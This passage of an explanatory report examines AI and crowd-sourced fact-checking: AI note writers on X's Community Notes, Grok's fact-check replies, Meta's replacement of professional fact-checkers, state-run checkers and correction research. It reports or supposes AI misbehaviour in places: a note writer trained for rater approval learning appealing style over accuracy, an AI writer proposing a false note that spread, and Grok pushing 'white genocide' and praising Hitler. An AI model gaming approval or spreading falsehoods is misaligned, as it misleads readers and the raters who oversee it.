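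Miller and colleagues report that over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while receiving 22% of contributors' ratings. Its share of ratings was lower partly because it deleted weak notes early, so volunteers stopped spending time on them. The writer was also fast. When someone else wrote a note on the same post, its note went up first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

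Among the posts on which X displayed a note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, 30% had notes only from people, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues present AI and human writers as complementary, with people doing best on fast-moving subjects and those that need knowledge of the context.

These figures deserve some trust despite the authors' stake in the results, because X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring program, so outsiders can recompute most of the figures. The choice of measures is more open to question, because they all concern speed, quantity or approval, and the paper includes no test of how many of the writer's notes were accurate.

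### Does "helpful" mean true?

A note that people of opposing views both find helpful is unlikely to be partisan spin. It can still be wrong, because contributors may not check the sources or both sides may share the same mistake. An accurate note that one side dislikes stays hidden, and over 90% of notes never appear, according to Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) in *COMMUNITYNOTES*.

In the MIT test, raters who criticised a note ticked "incorrect" for 24.0% of the AI notes and 22.6% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People preferred the AI notes for their tone and sources but saw no clear difference in accuracy.

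Approval is also easy to predict without checking any facts. Xing and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of notes that raters had judged helpful or unhelpful. Given only the text of a post and its note, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted the raters' judgement with an F1 of 0.92. This was easier than the task X faces, because the researchers left out notes on which raters had reached no consensus. A note's wording may also be some evidence of its accuracy, since careless writers are more likely to be wrong. But a system trained to win approval could learn to write in the style raters prefer, and its accuracy would improve only as far as raters noticed errors.

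Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of a writer's drafts are accurate, and that raters approve 13% of the accurate drafts and 4% of the inaccurate ones. About 97% of the displayed notes would then be accurate. If the writer got better at making inaccurate drafts appealing, so that raters approved 10% of them, that figure would fall to 92%. The approval statistics would not reveal the decline, because the overall approval rate would rise slightly, from 12.1% to 12.7%.

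Independent audits have produced different results. One in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of the notes it examined about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an audit of notes on health, found that 11.7% of the notes that raters had rated helpful failed a test of relevance and 14.0% failed a test of correctness. An AI system applied those tests, so these figures include its own errors. Two human experts then classified the errors in 89 notes that the system had judged relevant but incorrect. The results probably also differ partly because there is an unusual amount of published research on vaccines for note writers to cite.

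The *JAMA* audit predates AI writers, and people almost certainly wrote nearly all the notes in *Beyond the Crowd* too. Li and Bakker, like Miller and colleagues, measured only approval. The best accuracy figures for Community Notes are therefore for notes written by people, but by June 2026 a single program was writing more than half of the notes on display.

The rating stage has caught some plain errors. CJR found AI drafts that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term, or said his presidency ended in January 2021, and contributors kept them off the posts. But a draft can do harm even if it is never approved for public display. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that a current television clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated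 the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually posted a correction.

Community Notes also relies on professional fact-checkers, though it is sometimes expected to replace them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checks in at least 5% of English notes. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. In the MIT test, 3.9% of the AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of the human notes.

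### Asking Grok

X connected Grok to its public conversations in March 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers English-language fact-check requests made from February to September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X. The latest version includes 1,555,275 requests. In an earlier version with a slightly higher count, they made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics and current events.

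The comparison of Grok with three hired fact-checkers on 188 posts, mentioned in the previous section, comes from this study. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, just below the fact-checkers' 59.3% among themselves. An earlier version used 100 posts and was less favorable to the bots, with agreement of 54.5% for Grok, 57.7% for Perplexity and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. The margin of error for samples of this size is roughly seven to ten points either way, so the results can't show whether Grok was slightly worse than a professional or about equal. The bigger problem is that the fact-checkers often disagreed about whether a post was accurate, so matching their rate of agreement is weak evidence that Grok is right.

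The answer also depended on which bot a user asked. When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other called it false. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through a programming interface also agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Both groups questioned posts by Republicans more often, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do in similar studies. But when participants were told which model had written the check, Republicans and Democrats reacted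 differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. A checker's name can apparently become a partisan signal within months of its launch.

Grok does worst when there is little published information to find. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025 and found that Grok's verifications were sometimes inaccurate and contradicted one another. In 2026, Full Fact put false claims to several chatbots before and after publishing its own checks of them. After publication, Grok and one version of Google's Gemini used Full Fact's work to correctly identify some pictures of the Earth as AI-generated, but two other versions of Gemini still gave the wrong answer. A chatbot that improves after a professional has investigated a claim can spread the findings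 widely, but it hasn't replaced the investigation.

Grok's answers are also hard to check. In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren looked at its replies from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% gave a link or named a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Raters tend to reject Community Notes that lack a good source, but Grok's replies appear whether or not they have one.

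### What people doubt

Wack and Warren were mainly interested in the posts that people ask about. They took a 10% sample of requests such as "is this true?" and set aside replies and deleted posts, which left 29,294 posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those to be true. When asked about a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve. That is much closer agreement than Renault and colleagues found, but the figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts, on which agreement is harder to reach.

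About half the doubt on X may therefore fall on accurate posts. Some of the requests were jokes or taunts, but leaving those out raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%. Community Notes can't help with doubts about accurate posts, because X doesn't publicly show notes that confirm a post, whatever their ratings. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and 60.6% of the ratings on them were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading.

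The system covered few of the misleading posts. A displayed note appeared on 3.3% of the doubted posts, and 84.4% had no note at all. Grok gave about thirty answers for each post with a displayed note.

These figures give rough estimates of p and q from the argument about honesty, where p is the chance that a checker flags a misleading statement and q is the chance that it flags an honest one. If Grok's verdicts are treated as correct, X displayed notes on 7.0% of false posts and 1.6% of true ones, so p − q is 0.054. A speaker who gains 10 by misleading people would then have to lose more than 185 when flagged for honesty to be the better choice. With the hypothetical checker in the earlier example, a loss of just over 20 was enough. The real q is probably lower than 1.6%, since more than a third of the notes on posts judged true disputed the framing or a detail without denying the main claim.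 But even if q were zero, the required loss would be above 140.

### Who sees the answers

Grok answers far more questions than Community Notes does, but each answer reaches few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months on X for *Asking Grok*. X showed the typical reply 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. Most replies were deep in a thread, where hardly anyone but the person asking would look. Of the people who tried Grok, 76.8% asked it only once, though the short period and the bot's novelty may explain some of that.

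A displayed note appears under the post, where everyone who later sees the post can read it, and such notes reduce sharing. But in the sample that Bobek and colleagues studied, the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. By then, many of the people who would ever see the post had already seen it. Users who wanted a post verified typically asked Grok six hours after it was posted and had an answer within minutes. In 85.7% of the cases where a helpful note appeared, someone had already asked Grok.

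X now combines the two by using questions to Grok to decide which posts need notes in the lists it gives AI writers. Posts on the largest list have a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours on the smallest, which requires the most requests from users.

### What becomes of the volunteers

Community Notes depends on unpaid volunteers to write and rate notes, and there is some evidence that AI answers have made them less active. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how participation would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection, as Indicator reported. Three months of data is a weak basis for a projection, however, and Indicator had found that the programme was slowly declining anyway. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall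 but did not claim that Grok had caused it.

Bobek and colleagues found, however, that individual posts which attracted more questions to Grok were no less likely to attract requests for a note. Both findings could be true if potential contributors lost interest in the programme as a whole.

Miller and colleagues say that AI writing adds to human writing, and that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. That is 186 notes for every 100 before. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as in June, everyone else, including other AI writers, wrote only about 89. People would then be writing at least a tenth fewer displayed notes than a year earlier.

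Miller and colleagues infer that 42% of noted posts had only AI notes because people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those posts would have had no note without AI, but on others a volunteer would have written one. Volunteers who often find an AI note already there may stop looking for posts that need notes.

Raters are harder to replace than writers. If volunteers stopped writing notes, AI systems could still draft them, but people outside the company judge what appears only through ratings. SpaceXAI's paper describes contributors' attention as a finite resource, and more than half of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. Xing and colleagues showed that an AI system could predict those ratings quite well. If X used the predictions in place of the ratings, it would be claiming that people agreed about notes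 they had never read.

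## Who gets to decide what is true?

On X, Community Notes lets users who normally disagree decide which posts deserve a correction. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave that job to professional fact-checkers for eight years. It paid news organisations to check posts, then labelled the ones they rated false and showed them to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and adopt a system like Community Notes.

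### Why Meta dropped its fact-checkers

In a video, Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also cited the political climate after Donald Trump's election victory, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025). PolitiFact, which published the article, was one of the partners he was dropping. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in a blog post that the fact-checkers' own opinions had influenced what they chose to check, and that they had checked too much ordinary political argument.

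Others thought Meta was protecting itself. *Meta says it will end fact checking* (Huo, Bond and Allyn, 2025) described the decision as part of Silicon Valley's preparations for Trump's return to office. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributed it to fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with the high error rates of Meta's automated moderation. These explanations may be right, but a self-interested motive doesn't make the charge of bias false.

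Angie Holan, by then director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had never censored or removed posts, but had added information under a code that requires them to be nonpartisan. This is accurate but incomplete. Meta decided what happened to a post, but it did so after a fact-checker had rated it. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes the rules in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). They still apply outside the United States. If a fact-checker rates a post "false", "altered" or "partly false", Meta may show it less widely, stop recommending it or refuse it as an advertisement. The person who posted it can appeal. Opinions and politicians' own posts are exempt.

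### The case against the fact-checkers

The critics' best argument is that fact-checkers can create bias by choosing which claims to check, an objection political scientists had already raised in 2013. If two parties each make 100 false claims, and fact-checkers investigate 20 from one and 10 from the other, the published record will make the first party look twice as dishonest. Rechecking the verdicts would not reveal this bias, because every verdict could be correct.

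The British organisation Full Fact answers in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that fact-checkers concentrate on the most harmful claims. That is a sensible rule, but judging harm involves values. People with different politics may disagree about whether a false claim about vaccines is worse than a false claim about the police. In a 2023 survey of 150 academic experts on misinformation, most placed themselves left of centre and few to the right. These were researchers, not fact-checkers, but if fact-checkers have similar views, their judgements of harm could unintentionally favour one side.

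Holan's reply is least convincing about reach, because a label that also hides a post from some readers does more than add information. Meta also reduced the reach of some posts before anyone had checked them. In October 2020 Facebook limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, while it waited for a fact-check. The limit lasted only a few hours but became a Republican cause, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Zuckerberg later ended the practice. Platformer thinks this let hoaxes spread more widely while they awaited a check, and sees it as the first step towards ending the programme.

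Critics also point to government pressure. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that the Biden White House had pressed Meta for months to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. The Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) mentions this complaint in reporting his decision to replace fact-checking. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit about similar pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether officials had broken the law. Zuckerberg's complaint is mainly about Meta's own moderation, and it doesn't show that officials told fact-checkers what to write. But a user whose post lost reach usually couldn't tell whether a fact-checker, the company or an official was responsible.

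### Does one side share more falsehoods?

Defenders of fact-checking have a strong reply to the charge of bias. If one side shares more false claims, a fair checker will flag that side more often.

If a fact-checker flags one party more often than the other, that is weak evidence for or against bias. Suppose 6% of one party's posts and 3% of the other's are false, and a fair checker catches 60% of false posts from both. It flags 3.6% of the first party's posts and 1.8% of the second's. Now suppose 4% of both parties' posts are false, but a biased checker catches 60% of the first party's false posts and 30% of the second's. It flags 2.4% and 1.2%. In both cases, the first party is flagged at twice the rate of the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a measure of falsehood that doesn't come from the checkers suspected of bias.

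In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to have had their accounts suspended by the following year as users who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true whether professional fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or only Republicans rated the sites. The researchers found similar differences between conservatives and liberals in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

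Even a neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have affected conservatives more. However, the ratings apply to whole sites, and a poor site can publish a true story. The study shows that the gap in suspensions doesn't prove that Twitter's rules were biased, but it can't show that they were neutral.

In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand used Community Notes to compare posts by Republicans and Democrats. Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not overrepresented among X's users. Because a note needs approval from raters on both sides, left-leaning raters could not have produced this result alone.

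Contributors' choice of which posts to write notes on could still have contributed to the result. The Oversight Board cites studies showing that American contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts. If the left wrote more notes, more Republican posts would have had a chance of receiving one, because raters can only approve notes that someone has written. The study also doesn't show how many unflagged posts on each side were false.

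Renault and colleagues' later study, discussed in the previous section, also found that Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Grok's ratings are useful evidence because its owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for Trump and complained about liberal bias in other models. But both bots search many of the same news sites that fact-checkers read, so they aren't fully independent of them.

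Because several kinds of rater found a gap, biased fact-checkers are unlikely to explain all of it. But none of these studies shows that a particular organisation is unbiased. That would require comparing the claims it checked with those it saw and passed over, and few organisations publish the claims they pass over.

The result also limits how much better software can increase trust. If parties differ in how often they share falsehoods, an accurate claim-checker will flag some more often than others, and supporters of the party with more flags will have reason to suspect it of bias. A developer could equalise the flags only by ignoring some false claims or flagging some true ones.

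### What replaced the programme

Meta's Community Notes first appeared in the spring of 2025, and the company ended its fact-checking programme the same day, according to a notice reproduced by Social Media Today. The system runs on code that X had published. By September 2025, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had shown about 900 of them (6%).

The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* relays Holan's comparison with the European Union, where Meta put fact-check labels on about 35 million Facebook posts over the same six months. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Meta's software copies labels onto near-identical posts, so one investigation can produce thousands of labels. It still illustrates how widely a platform can apply a fact-check when it chooses to.

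Meta's notes programme has grown since then, reaching 1.4 million American contributors by September 2026, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Meta told Mantzarlis (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026) that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did with fact-checks under its American programme.

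Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, examined the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found Community Notes on 3.0% of them. For posts on X that AFP had checked, the figure was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

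Meta's figure and Mantzarlis's can both be right, because Meta counts all notes and he counts only those on posts AFP chose to check. His test uses a fact-checker's priorities as the standard, and critics of fact-checking dispute that standard. Still, most people would want false claims about vaccines and elections corrected, whatever they think of AFP.

Notes also apply to politicians, whom the old programme exempted. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that users put notes on politicians' posts in the American midterm elections of November 2026, the first nationwide vote since the change, though the notes were not always fact-checks. Notes carry no penalty, so a post with a note keeps its reach, as Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* points out.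 That answers the critics' complaint about hidden punishment, but it also means that a false post keeps spreading with no reduction in its reach.

### The Oversight Board's advice

Before taking notes to other countries, Meta asked the Oversight Board which ones to leave out. The Board's opinion of March 2026 names several kinds of country where notes could do harm:

- Where the government represses its critics, it might identify and punish contributors.
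- Where organised disinformation networks operate, they could vote their own notes into view.
- During wars and other crises, notes arrive too late. In the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in the English town of Southport, five accounts that spread falsehoods on X posted 1,060 times at the height of the unrest, and one post received a note.
- Where society divides along several lines, such as religion, caste and language, a program that looks for a single line of disagreement may treat two majorities who share a prejudice as a consensus.

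The Board also cites research on X showing that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, can suppress a helpful note. In the simplified example from the previous section, 16 of 20 raters found a note helpful, including four of the five on the right, and its note term was 0.5. If four more people join on the right and rate it unhelpful, the right's average falls from 0.8 to 0.44. The note term falls to 0.32, below the threshold of 0.4, so the note disappears because of four people, or 17% of the raters. X's real program discounts people whose ratings are often out of line, which makes an attack harder. On Meta's platforms, a displayed note is open to such an attack for two weeks, until its status locks.

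Fact-checkers' organisations welcomed the Board's opinion and sometimes overstated it. The EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, presented it as finding that notes are "inadequate as a standalone solution". The Board expressed "serious doubts" about notes as a main defence against harmful misinformation, but it had not evaluated how well they work in the United States and made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep professional fact-checking.

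In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, whose governments jail critics. Contributors can write and rate notes, but the public can't see them. Meta is keeping its fact-checkers there for now, but said it hoped notes would eventually make them unnecessary. Holan and AFP, which Meta pays for fact-checks in the region, objected.

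Just Security argues that the Oversight Board can act as a real check on a platform's power, but the Board's record so far is mixed. Meta asked it not to consider the product's design or algorithm, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. The Board requested a report on how Meta weighs the risks in each country, and Meta promised in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) to implement the request only "in part". That September, the Oversight Board (2026) said the report had not arrived, although the tests were under way. It urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

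### Governments against fact-checkers

American officials have meanwhile directed the charge of censorship at individual workers. On 2 December 2025 the State Department sent its missions a memo about H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work in the United States. The memo concerned applicants "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of protected expression in the country, according to *Ten Years After "Post-Truth," Fact-Checking Is "Censorship"* (Molloy, 2026). Reuters reported that officers were to search applicants' work histories for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation and online safety, and to declare ineligible those who had taken part in censorship. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner and campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

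A government that can refuse someone a visa for having worked as a fact-checker can influence what fact-checkers publish without contacting a platform. People who objected when the Biden White House pressured Meta have the same reason to object to this.

The profession is shrinking, though slowly. By Ryan's count for the Duke Reporters' Lab, closures exceeded launches by about twenty in 2025, a loss of roughly one project in twenty. Money is a more immediate danger, since most of the organisations in Poynter's survey have small budgets. The Oversight Board notes press reports that Meta renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026 at lower rates. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that at the profession's annual conference Holan also blamed AI-generated summaries, which answer readers' questions without sending them to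 the fact-checkers' pages. These finances also matter for automated claim-checkers, which do better when a professional has already investigated a claim.

### The same argument about AI

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

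The first principle would suit any claim-checker, because current systems are poor at recognising missing and conflicting evidence. Neutrality is harder to define. The order's own example of a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", a cause associated with the American left, so the order already defines part of what counts as ideology. A developer can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, which is less intrusive than having officials grade its answers. The order applies only to what the government buys, but companies usually sell similar models to everyone, so a large customer's idea of neutrality can affect what other people read.

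An owner can change a model's answers faster than any government. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, called the answer false and said he was working on it. In July xAI added a line to the published instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. Publishing the instructions didn't prevent this, but it let outsiders see the change.

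Republicans and Democrats react differently to Grok's name, which suggests that users also judge a fact-checker partly by its owner. An accurate answer can therefore fail to persuade people who distrust the company behind it.

### Fact-checking by the state

Some governments run their own fact-checkers. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes Russian projects that borrow the profession's language and methods. War on Fakes endorses claims that agree with the official account and dismisses the rest as manipulation. The Global Fact-Checking Network's name and initials closely resemble those of the International Fact-Checking Network. Lapsha.Media invites the public to submit supposed fakes, which also encourages people to report dissent. In Iran, fact-checkers associated with the regime found AI-altered protest pictures and presented them as evidence that the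 protests were staged.

In the Iranian case, the narrow finding that the picture was fake may have been correct. But a fake picture can depict a real event, and a claim-checker that returned "refuted" for the picture would have served the regime's purpose unless it also included what the evidence showed about the protests.

National AI models extend this control. Asmolov cites journalists' experiments in which the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT avoided questions about the war in Ukraine, and the Chinese model DeepSeek declined to discuss sensitive Chinese politics. Russian models also censored topics sensitive to China, and Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. American models have given distorted answers to political questions asked in Chinese, so state control isn't the only cause. A model trained on censored text can repeat its omissions without anyone instructing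 it to. Asmolov calls the evidence partial. The director of Russia's state news agency says the Global Fact-Checking Network already uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov takes this as a statement of intent, not proof of a working system.

He expects the wider movement for "AI sovereignty", in which states want control of the models their citizens use, to produce checkers that give incompatible answers, even among democracies. He proposes that models present several interpretations of contested events, with the assumptions behind each, instead of giving verdicts. He argues that such a tool would be less useful to an authoritarian government because it wouldn't declare one account to be the truth.

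This suits disputes about what an event means, but it does little to protect against a determined government, because whoever runs the tool still chooses which interpretations to show. A state could list its own denial of a massacre beside the survivors' testimony and call the result balanced. Asmolov insists that he isn't treating all claims as equally valid, but then the tool is back to giving verdicts, because it has to tell users which accounts the evidence contradicts.

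### Capture and appeal

Every authority on this list is vulnerable to interference, so it helps to compare who could take control of each one and how a person could contest its decisions.

| Who decides | Who could capture it | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Professional experts | Their funders, governments that can punish them, and a majority of colleagues with similar politics | Request a correction, or appeal where the platform allows it |
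| A bridging crowd | Organised raters, majorities that share a prejudice, and the platform that sets the rules | Rate the note and hope that others do too |
| A company's model | Its owner, governments that regulate it or buy from it, and people who plant text online | Complain to the company or ask another model |
| An open method with sources chosen by the user | The people who set the defaults, the makers of the underlying model, and the user's own prejudices | Change a source or an instruction and run the check again |

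Experts have the advantage, not shown in the table, of being spread across hundreds of organisations in more than a hundred countries. If someone takes control of one organisation, the others can still contradict it, but one change to the instructions of a company's model alters every answer it gives.

Crowd-sourced fact-checking has the weakest appeals. X lets a post's author ask for more ratings of a note, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it was exploring something similar, but neither option has a person consider the author's argument. This matters for the honesty argument in the first section, which depends on how often honest speakers are flagged, because appeals can undo some of those mistakes if someone decides them quickly enough.

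Anyone can contest a verdict in minutes if the checker's method is open, but nobody has to accept the result. Suppose a checker marks a councillor's claim that crime has fallen as "refuted". The councillor adds the police survey to its sources, and the verdict changes to "supported". Voters who use the old list will still see "refuted". Letting people choose their own sources could even reproduce Asmolov's incompatible checkers within a single household. Shared defaults would reduce the problem, but most people never change a default, so whoever sets it has much of the authority the design was meant to give users.

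### Trust lock-in

A fact-checking tool can become hard to displace even if it doesn't deserve its popularity, because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought says someone with an agenda could build a checker and present it as neutral. It considers it more likely that a mediocre tool would arrive first and keep its position, helped by a company with a commercial reason to make the tool recommend itself over its rivals.

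Forethought thinks automation makes this more urgent. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI systems take over the development work, the main constraint becomes computing power, which irresponsible organisations can also buy. Forethought therefore wants people to build open tools that outsiders can inspect, and to encourage their use early. It acknowledges that early adoption might itself cause lock-in, but doubts that this makes a bad outcome more likely. It argues that some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway, and that if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, that tool will be built by people who don't worry about it.

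The argument fails if the early effort brings lock-in forward, to a time when every checker is worse. Suppose that without the effort, the tool that ends up dominant has a 40% chance of deserving its trust. An open tool built by careful people has a 70% chance, and it becomes the dominant one with probability w. If early lock-in lowers both chances by d, then

chance that the dominant tool deserves its trust = 0.4 + 0.3w − d

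If the effort doesn't hasten lock-in, d is zero and any chance of winning is an improvement, as Forethought says. If d is 0.1, the effort helps only when w is above one-third. These numbers are invented, but the two unknowns that matter are how likely the open tool is to win and how much the effort hurries everyone else.

Recent history suggests that which fact-checker people use depends less on which arrives first than on who controls what people see. Professional fact-checkers had eight years on Facebook and Instagram before Meta ended their role in the United States. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview labels in its search results, although the format was open and many newsrooms used it. An open checker without a platform's backing could arrive early and still have few users. Platforms' control also weakens the worry that an early tool will become entrenched,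 if that tool depends on a platform, since the platform can remove it, though perhaps not for a good reason.

Openness has worked better as a means of inspection. X publishes its code and ratings, so researchers could measure how few raters it takes to suppress a note. The Oversight Board had only confidential summary figures for Meta's version and couldn't analyse its performance. But openness also helped spread X's design to Meta, which adopted the published algorithm and probably also its assumption that people disagree along a single line. The Board now warns about that assumption in countries unlike the United States. An open tool can therefore lock in a mistake too, although outsiders have a better chance of finding it.

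Forethought also suggests that groups with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's checkers instead of building their own. This would cost less and wouldn't require them to win users from a platform. But an evaluator needs an answer key to score the checkers, and the people who write it will be accused of being selective and biased, as the fact-checkers were.

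## Do corrections change what people believe and do?

A claim-checker's verdicts are useful only if they change what people believe or do. A correction is information shown to someone to replace a false belief or confirm a true one they doubt. It improves a decision only if the person sees it, accepts it, remembers it, and then shares, votes or acts differently because of it. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, by showing a correction to randomly chosen people and not to others. They know much more about how corrections affect beliefs than about how they affect decisions.

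### Do corrections make things worse?

For years, many journalists thought that correcting people made them more stubborn. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. One version also reported an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

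Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the plain article agreed, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was lower with the correction (13%) than without it (22%). Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a backfire effect. They suggested that people argue silently against unwelcome information, and that those who argue hard enough end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with.

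The study had only 33 conservatives, so different answers from a handful of them would have erased the result. The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version with 197 students, and the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. They offered several possible reasons for the change, including simpler wording and the war's declining importance to conservatives. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) wrote that corrections had backfired in two of the project's five experiments and complained that journalists had exaggerated the finding.

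A much larger study, Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), found no backfire in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, even on the kinds of polarised issue where they expected it. Mind Hacks' summary of the research, *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), reports that corrections improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

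Some of these corrections did not contradict the politician directly. One experiment paired Republican Paul Ryan's claim that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion with figures showing that abortions had fallen during Obama's first term. A reader could accept the figures and still agree with Ryan. The experiments therefore show that people accept unwelcome facts, but not that they give up the impression the politician wanted to create.

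Nyhan now regards backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice". This supports automating fact-checking, because if corrections usually backfired, cheaper checks would spread false beliefs faster.

### How much beliefs change, and for how long

Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants in total. On average, people who saw a fact-check had beliefs that were 0.29 standard deviations more accurate (Cohen's d) than those of people who didn't. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact-check had more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who didn't.

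Fact-checks had weaker effects when they used a "truth scale" such as PolitiFact's, refuted only part of a claim, or checked campaign statements. A checker that splits a sentence from a campaign speech into parts, refutes one of them and rates the whole sentence "half true" would be doing all three. The average effect may also be overestimated, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

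Fact-checks also reduce false beliefs outside the United States. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain at the same time. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the false claims raised it by less than 0.07. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

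Other researchers have found that the effects of corrections fade much faster. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey, Guess and colleagues surveyed the same Americans and Britons several times during the pandemic. In one survey, they randomly assigned half the people to read four articles debunking false claims, such as that antibiotics cure Covid-19, and the other half to read unrelated articles. They randomly assigned people again in the next survey, so some read the debunking articles twice.

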